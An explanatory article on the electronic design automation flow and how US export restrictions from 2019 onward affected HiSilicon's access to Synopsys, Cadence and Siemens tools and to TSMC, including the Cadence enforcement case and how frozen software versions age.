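# How Huawei's HiSilicon kept designing chips under US restrictions on design software

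## What does chip design software do, and what was HiSilicon before 2019?

HiSilicon is the chip design company of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. Its engineers design the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend processors in its AI systems. It owns no factory and relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. These chips contain billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so engineers design, simulate and check them with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three US-based vendors supply most of it. In 2019 and 2020 the US government cut HiSilicon off from normal access to their tools and from its main foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, but new Kirin and Ascend chips have kept appearing.

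### One block through the design flow

A phone processor contains many multipliers, circuits that multiply two numbers, and uses them when the phone sharpens a photograph or recognises speech. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-bit multiplier made of 342 cells among its test circuits for layout software. A cell is a ready-made group of transistors that does one elementary job, such as combining two signals or storing one bit. A 16nm chip that HiSilicon had finished by early 2015 contained more than 50 million components, according to Synopsys (2015), one of HiSilicon's tool vendors.

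The work starts with a specification, such as a circuit that multiplies two numbers and produces a new result at every tick of a 2 GHz clock. An engineer turns this into code in a hardware description language. The code defines which values the circuit stores at each tick and what arithmetic happens in between, a level of description called register-transfer level (RTL). It doesn't include transistors or distances. A mistake here, such as reading a negative number as a large positive one, takes a minute to correct if somebody notices it. Later steps are unlikely to catch it, because most of them only check that the layout matches the code.

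Engineers look for design errors mainly by simulation. The simulator takes the code and a set of test inputs and computes the circuit's outputs cycle by cycle, as an appendix to *A Lightweight High-Throughput Collective-Capable NoC for Large-Scale ML Accelerators* (2026) explains. Two 16-bit inputs allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, which a fast computer can get through. A whole processor has more possible states than anyone could try, so its engineers test a sample and also use emulators, machines that run the description much faster than a simulator can. These tests can still miss errors. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which students at five European universities take designs through the whole flow. The students learned from trials on reprogrammable chips that a successful simulation is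 necessary but not sufficient for a working chip.

Logic synthesis turns the code into a netlist, which is a list of cells and the connections between them. The tool also needs a library of cells from the foundry and a timing target. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), it rewrites the code as a network of very simple logic, shortens the slowest chains in that network and then maps the result onto the foundry's cells. No layout exists yet, so the tool has to estimate how long the wires will be. If the estimate is bad, the circuit turns out too slow once it is laid out, and the engineer has to synthesise it again. Synopsys said that a closer match between its synthesis and layout tools could save up to three weeks.

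Placement and routing give the netlist that shape. The engineer divides the chip's area among its blocks and lays a grid of power wires over it. The tool then gives each of the 342 cells a position, builds a branching network that brings the clock to every register at nearly the same moment, and runs the signal wires through a stack of metal layers. The output is a layout, the exact outline of every piece of material on the chip. Li and colleagues stress that these steps depend strongly on one another, since a poor division of the area constrains placement, and crowded placement uses up the room and timing margin that the clock and wires need. An early error therefore tends to surface late, and *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times.

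The quality of the design tool also affects the chip. HiSilicon tried Innovus, a layout tool from the US vendor Cadence, on a signal-processing block and reached its target of 1.2 GHz in 20% less area than with its previous tool, according to the announcement in Fierce Sensors' *HiSilicon Adopts Cadence Innovus Implementation System for Production DSP Designs*. That is a vendor's figure for one block, and vendors publicize their good results. Still, it illustrates why tool quality matters. With a weaker tool, the same engineers may well finish the same chip, but it would be larger, slower or use more power.

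The next step is extraction, in which the tool uses the layout and the foundry's data on its metal layers to compute the electrical resistance and capacitance of every wire. Both grow with length, so the delay along a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length. Errors in extraction are hard to notice. If the foundry's data understate the capacitance, every later delay estimate is too low, and the manufactured chip is slower than predicted.

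Those figures feed sign-off, the final checks of timing, power and layout rules before manufacture. For timing, the tool adds up the delays on every path from one register to the next and compares the sum with the clock period *T*:

slack = *T* − (register delay + gate delay + wire delay + setup time)

Setup time is how long a signal must stay stable before the next register can store it. At 2 GHz the clock period is 500 picoseconds. Suppose the multiplier's slowest path needs 40 for the register, 300 for the gates, 110 for the wires and 30 for setup. That leaves 20 picoseconds of slack, so the path passes. But transistors vary slightly, so engineers add a margin. In one exercise by Li and colleagues, the solver has to lengthen the delays on the data path by 8.1%. For the multiplier, this raises the register, gate and wire delays from 450 picoseconds to about 486. The slack becomes minus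 16, and the multiplier goes back to placement and routing. Some finished chips fail if the margin is too small, but an overly large margin makes the design slower than necessary.

The power check uses the same extracted data and a record of how often each signal switches, which comes from simulating the netlist. It calculates how much power the block uses and how far its supply voltage dips. A deep enough dip slows the gates and invalidates the timing result.

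Two checks of the layout remain. The design-rule check compares every shape with the foundry's limits on properties such as width and spacing; a violation may mean that the factory cannot print a feature reliably. Layout-versus-schematic reconstructs the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist to find missing connections or short circuits. The company then hands the finished file to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Errors found before tape-out take engineering time to fix, while those found later require a new set of masks (the stencils through which the factory prints each layer), another manufacturing run and several months. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) estimates that the cost of designing a chip for the newest process rose more than 18-fold between 2006 and 2020.

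They also count more than 40 steps in the complete flow and note that only a few companies sell tools for all of them. A set of tools that covers everything from circuit description to finished layout is called a full flow. Many smaller vendors do well with one or two steps, but a company needs tools for every step to tape out a chip.

### Why the tools depend on the foundry

From synthesis onwards, every step above uses information that only the foundry can supply, namely its cells, its rules and the properties of its metal. Foundries deliver this as a process design kit, or PDK. *PROBE3.0* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2023) lists the kit's main contents as transistor models, cell libraries, files that guide the routing, and models of the wires' resistance and capacitance. A company without a factory could not design chips without this kit. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026), in a review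 of the industry's history, says the kit lets designers finish a chip under known rules without controlling the manufacturing process. The split between design firms and foundries depends on this.

A kit works only with certain tools. For wire extraction alone, Choi and colleagues had to prepare their process data in separate file formats for the Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys tools. A new vendor of design software therefore needs the foundry's cooperation, and the kits for advanced processes are highly confidential. Reinsch and Junusova cite this close work between foundries and established vendors as one reason start-ups find the market hard to enter.

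The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and labels it 16nm, 7nm and so on, though these names no longer correspond to any measured length on the chip. A new node changes the transistors, the wires and the design rules, so it needs a new design kit. The changes can be extensive, as in the move to FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the surface as a thin fin. Bhanushali and Tembe (2020), in *Development of a Predictive Process Design kit for 15-nm FinFETs*, had to write new design rules and also alter the rules by which the software recognises a transistor in a layout. A FinFET must have a whole number of fins, so its strength can change only in whole steps. Engineers at Arm, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK*, give this as one reason even basic cells become difficult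 to design at 7nm.

A new kit is not enough if the tools can't apply its rules, so an unchanged program that works at one node can fail at the next. At 16nm and below, some wires lie closer together than a single exposure can print. The foundry splits such a layer between two masks, a technique called double patterning, and neighbouring wires have to go on different masks. Engineers call a wire's mask assignment its colour. A kit can include the rule about neighbouring wires, but a routing program that doesn't track colour will produce layouts that break it. Synopsys called the combined arrival of FinFETs and double patterning potentially disruptive, and built support for the new placement and routing rules into the tools that HiSilicon used at 16nm. A year later, Synopsys (2016) was adding fully colour-aware routing and lithography-aware placement for designs at 10nm and below.

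Older nodes are far easier to design for. In May 2026, students at the Technical University of Denmark submitted a 130nm chip for manufacture that they had designed with free, open-source tools. Pezzarossa and colleagues report that the programme's designers used commercial software for 22nm.

### The three large EDA vendors

That commercial software comes mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA was an American company called Mentor Graphics until the German group Siemens bought it, and it is still based in the United States. The three companies together held about 75% of the world market in 2021, according to DIGITIMES Asia, a Taiwanese trade publication.

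Figures for China are less consistent. Reinsch and Junusova, writing in October 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the three vendors' share of the Chinese market at nearly 70% in one passage and over 80% in another. They also give two figures for the vendors' world share, about 70% and about 75%. They give no year for any of these figures and do not explain the differences. They write that the three had about 90% of the Chinese market around six years earlier. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) gives the three 80–90% of a Chinese market worth about $3.75 billion in 2024, whereas Reinsch and Junusova value that market at $1.69 billion in 2023. The two valuations almost certainly cover different things.

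According to figures from the research firm ChipInsights, reproduced by DIGITIMES Asia, mainland Chinese vendors had 12.5% of their home market and 2% of the world market in 2022. That left 87.5% of the Chinese market for all foreign vendors, including a few smaller ones, which fits a combined share of 80% or more for these three much better than one of 70%. Whatever their exact share, a Chinese chip designer who wanted a full design flow for an advanced node in early 2019 bought it from them.

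### HiSilicon in early 2019

HiSilicon was the most important such customer in China. The company was founded in October 2004, but its forerunner, Huawei's ASIC Design Center, dates from 1991, according to the distributor WPG Holdings' profile, *Hisilicon Technologies Co., Ltd*. In *HiSilicon*, its 2020 entry for the European design conference DATE, the company reported more than 7,000 employees, 200 chip models and 8,000 patent filings. As early as 2017, the industry association SEMI placed it among the world's ten largest fabless companies, which design chips but own no factories.

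Huawei owned all of HiSilicon and bought nearly all of its output. Gu (2020), in *HiSilicon No Longer Huawei's Captive Chipmaker*, described it as China's largest chip design company, which had always had a single customer but had quietly begun to sell some chips elsewhere. This gave Huawei phone processors that its competitors could not buy. In early 2019 the latest was the Kirin 980, from August 2018. Huawei (2018) announced the Ascend line in Shanghai on 10 October 2018 as a family of AI processors for everything from data centres to small devices. Gizchina's *Huawei releases two "advanced" AI chips* reported that the first two, the Ascend 910 on a 7nm process and the Ascend 310 on 12nm, were due in the second quarter of 2019.

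HiSilicon relied on TSMC to manufacture its most advanced chips, and the two had brought new processes into use together. In September 2014, TSMC presented a HiSilicon chip as the first fully working network processor that any foundry had made with FinFETs (TSMC 2014). It combined 16nm logic chips and a 28nm input/output chip in one package. Its 32 processor cores were Cortex-A57s, a design HiSilicon had licensed from Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in almost every phone. Later HiSilicon chips used Arm's Cortex-A72 and Cortex-A53, but the neural-network core of the Ascend chips used HiSilicon's own architecture, DaVinci.

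The vendors' press releases document the dependence on American tools in unusual detail. Besides the Synopsys announcements of 2015 and 2016, Cadence (2014) lists what HiSilicon had licensed for 16nm, and an older, undated notice, Electronic Specifier's *Synopsys chosen as primary EDA partner by Hisilicon*, fills in several steps. Side by side they cover nearly the whole flow twice:

| Step | From Synopsys | From Cadence |
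|---|---|---|
| Simulation | VCS | Incisive |
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler | none named |
| Placement and routing | IC Compiler, later IC Compiler II | Encounter, later Innovus |
| Extraction | StarRC | Quantus QRC |
| Timing sign-off | PrimeTime | Tempus |
| Power sign-off | PrimeTime PX | Voltus |
| Layout checks | IC Validator | Physical Verification System |

In 2009 HiSilicon also chose an emulator from Mentor, the third vendor, to test complete systems, according to the company announcement *HiSilicon adopts Mentor's Veloce hardware emulator* (2009).

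Press releases like these are written to promote the seller, and the two rivals' claims can hardly both be literally true. In December 2014 Cadence announced that HiSilicon would greatly expand its use of Cadence tools at 16nm. Three months later a HiSilicon director told Synopsys that the company had chosen the Synopsys platform for all of its FinFET work. The releases do show that HiSilicon had competing American products for most design steps, all from suppliers subject to US law. The 2014 agreement also committed Cadence and HiSilicon to work together on design flows for 10nm and 7nm, more than four years before the restrictions.

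HiSilicon's conference profile also says the company "developed an advanced EDA design platform". This probably means the scripts, methods and in-house utilities that most large chip designers build around vendors' programs, though it might mean design tools of its own. In the Cadence release, however, the company said it "relies on partners like Cadence".

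## What did the United States cut off, and by which rules?

The United States imposed the restrictions in stages between May 2019 and August 2020. The first barred American companies from supplying HiSilicon, which ended its normal access to new design software. The later ones extended US law to chips that foreign factories, above all TSMC's, made for Huawei. All are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

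### The Entity List entry of May 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. Nobody may supply organisations on this list with US-controlled items without a licence. The notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), names HiSilicon Technologies and HiSilicon companies in Wuhan and Suzhou. BIS cited a US indictment that charged Huawei with 13 offences, including supplying banking services to Iran without a licence. It listed affiliates such as HiSilicon mainly because Huawei might otherwise use them to evade the restrictions.

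The entry requires a licence for every item "subject to the EAR". BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. The notice exempted only shipments already on their way that day.

The Federal Register (2020) notice of a later Huawei rule lists the main categories of items subject to the EAR. They include US-origin items anywhere in the world, foreign-made items with more than a certain percentage of controlled US content, and some foreign-made items that are the direct product of US technology or software. The percentage test mattered for Arm's licences. Design tools from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor are of US origin, so a copy of a Synopsys program on a server in Shenzhen is still subject to the EAR.

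The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The 2019 notice did not require HiSilicon to delete or stop using the tools it already had.

Four days later BIS softened the entry with a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that companies could use without applying. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), it was meant to give network operators time to make other arrangements. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) permitted four activities:

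- maintaining existing networks and equipment under contracts signed by 16 May 2019, including software updates;
- supporting Huawei handsets that were already available to the public;
- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products;
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised standards bodies.

Everything else still needed an individual licence. Without one, an American company could send a security patch for a Huawei phone already in use, but could not sell HiSilicon a tool for designing the next phone's processor. BIS never reopened the supply of design software. It extended the temporary licence into August 2020 and then let it expire, keeping only the permission for security research.

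### What the vendors stopped supplying

The entry covers almost everything that passes between a design-software vendor and its customer. New tools and updates are both software, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a download as an export, as its 2025 *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* shows. The order also quotes the regulations' definition of technology, which includes the information necessary to install, use, maintain or repair an item. Much of what a vendor's support engineers tell a customer fits that definition. For a renewal, the vendor usually has to send a new licence key, the file or code that unlocks installed software for a fixed term. From 16 May 2019, new licences, renewals, updates and technical support therefore all depended on permission that BIS would normally refuse.

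Each vendor's actual conduct is less well documented. The best evidence concerns Cadence, because BIS investigated it and Cadence admitted the conduct described in the order. Cadence had procedures for ending business with customers that BIS put on the Entity List, and it applied them to Huawei. But gaps in its systems let Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading software after they were listed. These downloads took place between September 2016 and December 2021, though Huawei's cannot have begun before it was listed in May 2019.

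Cadence did not send the three companies keys for most of this software, and a downloaded program is of little use without a required key. The companies may have received keys for the rest, or some of it may not have needed one. The order does not break the figures down by company or name the programs. It is therefore evidence that Cadence generally cut off Huawei's keys, with an unknown number of exceptions, but it can't establish that HiSilicon obtained a working new tool from Cadence after the listing.

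The evidence about Synopsys is second-hand. Gizchina's *Huawei Kirin chip designer stops providing updates* relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Synopsys would no longer provide software updates to HiSilicon. The report dates to 2019, since the Kirin 985 and 990 were still unreleased. Their designs were complete, and Gizchina expected no effect on them. That is plausible because updates matter most for the next chip and the next manufacturing process.

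Three years later, the cut-off looked less certain. Electronics360's *Synopsys under investigation for allegedly supplying software to Chinese vendors* (2022) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commerce Department was examining whether Synopsys had provided design tools to HiSilicon and SMIC through affiliates in China. The report did not identify the tools. Synopsys denied wrongdoing, and an investigation is weak evidence that it supplied them.

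The law applied from the same day to the American software of Mentor, by then owned by Siemens, but it is unclear when Mentor stopped serving HiSilicon. CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys* judged that neither Mentor nor the Chinese vendor Empyrean offered a complete alternative to Synopsys and Cadence.

### The direct product rule of 2020

TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips after the Entity List entry. A chip made in Taiwan is not of US origin, and the foreign direct product rule in force in 2019 covered only foreign-made items in certain sensitive categories, such as those that BIS controls for national security reasons. It generally did not cover ordinary phone processors. HiSilicon could keep designing with the American tools it had and sending the designs to Taiwan.

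In *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the US Department of Commerce complained that Huawei had continued to design semiconductors with US software and to have them made in overseas foundries that used US equipment. The department thereby confirmed that the first year of restrictions had not stopped HiSilicon's design work, though it did not name the software tools or give details.

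BIS responded with a new direct product rule for Huawei, effective 15 May 2020. It attached "footnote 1", which contained two separate triggers, to the entries of Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates.

One trigger concerns design software. Under the May version, a foreign-made item was subject to the EAR if a footnote 1 company had produced or developed it and it was the direct product of US-controlled software or technology in certain categories. The Federal Register notice gives the example of a circuit design that such a company makes with electronic design automation software. The categories include 3D991, which covers much of Cadence's design software according to BIS's order on the company. The order designates some other Cadence tools as EAR99, meaning they are subject to the regulations but not on the control list. The footnote's categories don't include EAR99 software, so a design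 made only with such tools would not meet this trigger, but it is doubtful that anyone could design a whole phone processor that way.

The other trigger concerns factory equipment. A chip made abroad from a Huawei design was covered if the factory, or a "major component" of it, was the direct product of certain US technology or software. A major component means any equipment essential to producing the chip, including test equipment. Equipment made from US technology can count regardless of where it was built.

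The Commerce Department and the law firm ArentFox Schiff describe the software trigger slightly differently. The department's release gives semiconductor designs as its example for the software trigger and finished chipsets for the equipment trigger. ArentFox Schiff's note to clients, *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, applies the software trigger to manufactured chips too. In its example, a Hong Kong company uses US 3D991 software to lay out a chip for Huawei, and the chips it then manufactures are subject to the rule. If that reading is correct, a chip designed with American software falls under US law even if the factory has no American equipment. The difference would have affected few foundries in 2020, because the equipment trigger would have applied to most of them anyway.

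Both triggers required a licence only if the supplier knew the item was destined for a footnote 1 company. Under a grace period, chips already in production before 15 May 2020 could go to Huawei without a licence if they left the foundry's country before 14 September.

The May rule applied only if Huawei or an affiliate had developed the chip's design or the technology behind it, so Huawei could still buy comparable chips that other companies had designed. Commenters pointed out this large gap, and some asked how a foundry was supposed to know whose design a chip was when several firms had contributed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with both points by dropping the condition. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective 17 August, applies the equipment trigger to a chip "no matter from whose design". The supplier needs a licence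 if it knows that the item will go into a product that a footnote 1 company makes, buys or orders, or that such a company is a party to the transaction. The rule covers unfinished wafers as well as finished ones.

BIS also wanted to stop listed companies from using a foundry's design rules to get their own chipsets made if US software or technology had gone into those rules. A designer who had replaced every American tool could therefore still depend on American software through the foundry's process design kit.

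BIS also turned down several requests to narrow the rule. An industry association wanted to exempt older technology and mentioned chips at 28nm, 65nm and 130nm; BIS replied that it needed to review all transactions. Another commenter asked it to promise licences for non-sensitive US items that Huawei could easily get elsewhere, including those in the 3x991 categories, which cover 3D991 design software. BIS kept the presumption of denial, with one exception. It reviews applications case by case for foreign-made items that can support telecoms equipment and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G.

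The U.S. Department of Commerce says the August rule restricts foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". In practice, the rule cut HiSilicon off from TSMC, its main foundry. HiSilicon had kept designing chips after losing updates to its design tools a year earlier, but from mid-September 2020 it could no longer get them made at TSMC.

### Why a tool on sale in China can be barred to Huawei

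The restrictions described so far target a company. Other Chinese chip designers could keep buying the same Synopsys and Cadence tools, because BIS controls most of this software only lightly. Cadence's 3D991 software is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not create a licence requirement for China, and EAR99 items need a licence only in special circumstances, such as when the buyer is on the Entity List. A vendor could therefore sell a placement tool to a chip start-up in Shanghai but would commit an offence by sending the same file to HiSilicon without a licence.

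Such a control depends on the vendor knowing who its customers are. The Cadence order, which did not involve Huawei, is an example. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List since February 2015. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent about $45 million of design hardware, software and chip technology to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Some staff had good reason to know this. One employee warned colleagues by email to be careful about the name, and technicians installed equipment on the university's campus. After Cadence's lawyers stopped the account in 2020, the company transferred the software to Phytium, a related chip designer that was not yet on the list. BIS treated the transfer as a further violation because the regulations forbid dealing in an item that the supplier has reason to know was exported illegally.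 Cadence's civil penalty was $95.3 million.

In August 2022 BIS began controlling exports of design software for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), in which the gate encloses the channel on every side. GAAFETs succeed FinFETs at the most advanced nodes. This control applies to a technology, so a supplier needs a licence to provide the software to a Chinese company even if that company has never been on the Entity List.

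Vendors found it hard to tell which software this control covered, because one layout program may handle both FinFETs and GAAFETs. *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) reported that Synopsys and others asked BIS to explain the term "specially designed". In the newsletter ChinaTalk, policy researchers Richardson and Aarne write that vendors asked whether the control applied to a GAAFET tool identical to one for other transistors. They write that the ambiguity let vendors adapt their software and keep selling Chinese engineers versions without the GAAFET functions.

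The 2022 control changed very little for HiSilicon. The Entity List already barred it from all American design software, for any type of transistor. HiSilicon also couldn't have used GAAFET tools for a real product at the time, because only Samsung had a working GAAFET process, according to Richardson and Aarne, and the 2020 rule blocked HiSilicon's access to foreign foundries. The control matters more for Chinese designers that can still buy American tools and might want to move to a GAAFET process.

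The US government has also restricted design software by country. The Standard's *US restricts chip design software sales to China sources say* described letters in which the Commerce Department told the vendors to stop supplying China. This restriction lasted from May to July 2025. When it ended, sales to Chinese companies in general resumed, but Huawei remained restricted, as it had been since 2019.

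### The rules applied to two Kirin chips

Two HiSilicon designs, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made in 2020, and the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made in 2023, show how the two triggers work. The Kirin 9000 fell under the May 2020 rule. The Kirin 9000S appeared after BIS had moved its direct product rules to section 734.9 of the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The move did not change the rules' substantive scope, according to Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule to clarify reorganize and correct* (2022).

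| Test | Kirin 9000, TSMC, 2020 | Kirin 9000S, SMIC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a footnote 1 company the customer? | Yes | Yes |
| Did US-controlled software in a listed category help produce the design? | Almost certainly | Undocumented |
| Did the factory use equipment derived from listed US technology? | Yes | Very likely |
| Does the rule cover this kind of delivery? | Yes, export from Taiwan | Yes, transfer within China |
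| Does a grace period apply? | For some chips | No |
| How would BIS review an application? | Presumption of denial | The same, unless the chip is limited to 4G or below |

No public document lists the tools used to design the Kirin 9000, but HiSilicon had relied on American tools for nearly every design step, and it could hardly have designed a chip at this level without them. The design therefore met the software test and was subject to the EAR. HiSilicon had bought its licences legally before May 2019, but that would not have exempted the design, because the test depends on the software's origin and category, not on when it was bought.

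TSMC's factories used US equipment, and under the rule's equipment test, one essential US machine is enough to require a licence. The Kirin 9000 would therefore have needed a licence even if HiSilicon had designed it entirely with Chinese software.

The May rule's grace period depended on when TSMC started a wafer and when it shipped the chips. If TSMC started a wafer on 1 May 2020 and shipped the chips to Huawei on 1 September, the delivery was legal without a licence. If it shipped the same chips on 1 October, it needed a licence. A wafer started on 1 June needed one whatever the shipping date. The August rule included a second grace clause, for production begun before 17 August, but this applied to the changes made in August. It probably did not help HiSilicon's own designs, which the May rule already covered. Huawei could therefore legally receive a limited stock of Kirin 9000s but could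 not replenish it.

It is uncertain whether the software test covers the Kirin 9000S. If HiSilicon used American tools in a listed category, even old copies, the design was subject to the EAR. If it used only Chinese tools, the answer depends on whether SMIC, the foundry, used American software to prepare its design rules or design kit.

The equipment test makes that uncertainty less important. SMIC has not published a list of the machines that made this chip, but BIS counts any equipment in the listed categories as essential if it is used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing. Richardson and Aarne write that SMIC stopped its 14nm production within a year of the October 2022 controls because it lacked essential American equipment. If they are right, the company still depended heavily on such machines. SMIC very likely needed a US licence to deliver the Kirin 9000S,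 even though both companies are Chinese and even if the chip never left China.

TSMC depended on American equipment and customers, so it had strong reasons to comply. SMIC, however, was itself on the Entity List, and its deliveries to another Chinese company crossed no border where officials could stop them. The existence of the Kirin 9000S is therefore poor evidence of what the rules allowed. It is also weak evidence about design software, because the chip would probably have needed a licence whichever tools HiSilicon used.

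### The law in December 2026

The basic rule has not changed since August 2020, and BIS restated it in the 2025 order on Cadence. Nobody may export, re-export or transfer any item subject to the regulations to Huawei without authorisation, and no licence exceptions are available. HiSilicon has its own Entity List entry with the same requirement. In December 2026 it is almost certainly still illegal for Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens to send HiSilicon a new tool, an update or a renewed key without a licence from BIS. A foreign foundry with US-derived equipment also needs a licence to make HiSilicon's chips. Other Chinese designers can buy most American design tools, apart from those for GAAFETs, if they are not on the Entity List and do not pass the software to a company that is.

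## How do licensed tools and designs keep working after the supplier withdraws?

The design programs that HiSilicon had installed before May 2019 kept working after the United States added Huawei to the Entity List. They run on the customer's own computers, and the vendor limits their use mainly through a licence key with an end date. How long the tools stay useful depends on when the keys expire and whether the old tools can handle the customer's new chips.

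### What a customer buys

Chip designers mostly rent their software. According to Cadence's *2019 Annual Report*, the company mainly sells time-based licences, generally for two to three years. Customers usually pay over the life of the licence and receive updates throughout. Cadence sells a small portion of its software under perpetual licences, which don't expire but don't include the right to new technology.

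Synopsys' *End-User Software License and Maintenance Agreement* (2014) is a standard form, and a customer of HiSilicon's size almost certainly negotiated its own terms. Under the form, Synopsys delivers the program and the key separately. The customer may install the program on one or more computers, but the key works only on the computer it identifies. The right to use the program ends when the term expires. Some licences include maintenance, which consists of technical support and updates, while other customers have to buy it separately.

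The export ban presumably let HiSilicon keep using what it had lawfully received, because running a program already on one's own server is not an export, re-export or transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) does not say this expressly, but it does say that Huawei may pay for items that a supplier lawfully shipped. The ban therefore did not force HiSilicon to default on existing contracts for software paid for in instalments.

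| What HiSilicon had or needed | After the listing of May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Installed program | Runs as long as there is a valid key |
| Fixed-term key already delivered | Works until its end date |
| Perpetual licence | Has no end date, but brings no new technology |
| Renewal key | Requires a BIS licence |
| Updates and bug fixes | Stop at once without a BIS licence |
| Technical help from the vendor | Mostly stops at once without a BIS licence |
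| Emulator sent to the vendor for repair | Cannot come back without a BIS licence |

A hardware failure could end a licence early. Under the Synopsys form, a customer whose key server breaks down may ask permission to set up a temporary backup on another computer. A permanent replacement would normally need a new key, which Synopsys could not send to HiSilicon without a BIS licence.

Until December 2024, the relevant section of the regulations dealt with "access information" and did not otherwise address licence keys, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice. BIS then added that a key needs the same authorisation as the software it unlocks, even if it is a renewal key for a listed company that already has the software. BIS called the change a clarification. The earlier wording may have let a vendor dispute this requirement, but Cadence, at least, was already withholding most keys.

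### What the Cadence case adds

The settlement between the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Cadence is the best documentary evidence that programs and their keys are separate in practice. It describes three listed companies that got programs but not most of the keys. BIS dates Huawei's downloads between 29 May 2019 and 14 April 2021, so the first came 13 days after Huawei was listed, and the gap in Cadence's systems stayed open to the company for almost two years.

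If Huawei could run any of the later downloads, its copies of some Cadence programs may be as recent as spring 2021, rather than May 2019. But BIS did not say whether Huawei used them, or whether keys that Huawei already held would have worked with newer versions. The charge concerns Huawei Technologies, the parent company, so the files may not have reached HiSilicon.

The copies also differ in legal status. The prohibition on dealing in illegally exported items covers using or even storing them. HiSilicon could presumably run a program it lawfully received in 2018, but it would commit a violation if it knowingly used a copy of the same program from an unlicensed download in 2020.

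### How a frozen version ages

A frozen version is a release that the customer may still run but that no longer gets updates or support. It still gives the same results on the same input, but it becomes less useful as chips and the foundry's processes change and competitors get better tools.

Bugs are the most immediate problem. HiSilicon's engineers will know many of the faults in a program they have used for years and can avoid the commands that trigger them. The vendor would normally fix a new fault or suggest a way around it. Without that help, the customer has to find the cause by experiment, because it does not have the source code and the Synopsys form forbids reverse engineering. Crashes delay work, but a bug in timing analysis or wire extraction is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed until the finished chip fails. HiSilicon had some protection because it had licensed competing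 Synopsys and Cadence tools for most steps and could compare their results for as long as it had valid keys for both.

Cadence told investors that it must continuously re-engineer its products for the physics of each new process node. Some changes in a foundry's layout rules, though, need no new software. If the foundry increases the minimum distance between two wires, an old program can usually read the new number from the rule file and apply it. But if the foundry introduces a kind of rule for which the program has no command, as happened with the mask colours of double patterning, a new file won't help.

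The foundry's process design kit also changes between nodes. Richardson and Aarne estimate that foundries update these kits about once a month on average, with a range of every few weeks to every three months. The estimate is rough because it is based on claims by four Chinese online writers. At that rate, a foundry would have issued about 50 updates between the listing in May 2019 and the appearance of the Kirin 9000S in August 2023. Most updates probably change only data that an old tool can still read. But Richardson and Aarne add that foundries generally support only the latest kit, so a designer whose tool can't read that kit may not get help with an earlier one. Foundries also certify tools for sign-off, and a large foundry has little reason to certify a version that the vendor replaced years ago.

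Old design tools take longer to process larger chips. Cadence's report refers to Moore's law, the observation that chip complexity doubles about every 24 months. At that rate, a chip designed in 2023 would have four times as many components as one from 2019. If running time grew in proportion, a two-day routing run would take eight days, and engineers repeat such runs many times. Using faster computers and splitting the chip into smaller blocks make up for part of this. The restrictions on manufacturing also reduced the load on HiSilicon's old tools, because they kept its phone chips from growing at the pace of Moore's law. After HiSilicon lost access to TSMC, it had to use SMIC's 7nm-class processes, which fit fewer transistors into the same area than the TSMC process used for the Kirin 9000.

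The total disadvantage of using an old version is hard to measure. The Synopsys form forbids customers to disclose benchmark results to third parties, which helps explain why most published comparisons come from the vendors. HiSilicon's 20% reduction in area with Innovus is only a rough guide, because it came from switching to a different product, not a newer version.

### What a cooperative foundry can change

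This ageing depends largely on the foundry. TSMC has many customers who use current tools, so it would have little commercial reason to keep its design kits compatible with old software for one customer. But the US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, so SMIC's own engineers also lost normal access to new American tools. Engineers need such tools to build and test a design kit, so SMIC's kit for its 7nm-class processes probably had to work with software from about 2020 anyway, unless SMIC had Chinese replacements or obtained licences for newer versions.

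A foundry in this position can help a customer with frozen tools by supplying its rule files in the older format and keeping one version of the kit in use for years. If the old router can't handle a complicated spacing rule, the foundry can replace the rule with a simpler and stricter one, such as a larger distance everywhere. The layout will then be safe to manufacture but will take up more area. The foundry can also run the final layout check itself with a different program. All of this takes engineers' time, but it is much less work than writing a new layout tool. The idea that SMIC did any of this for HiSilicon remains an inference.

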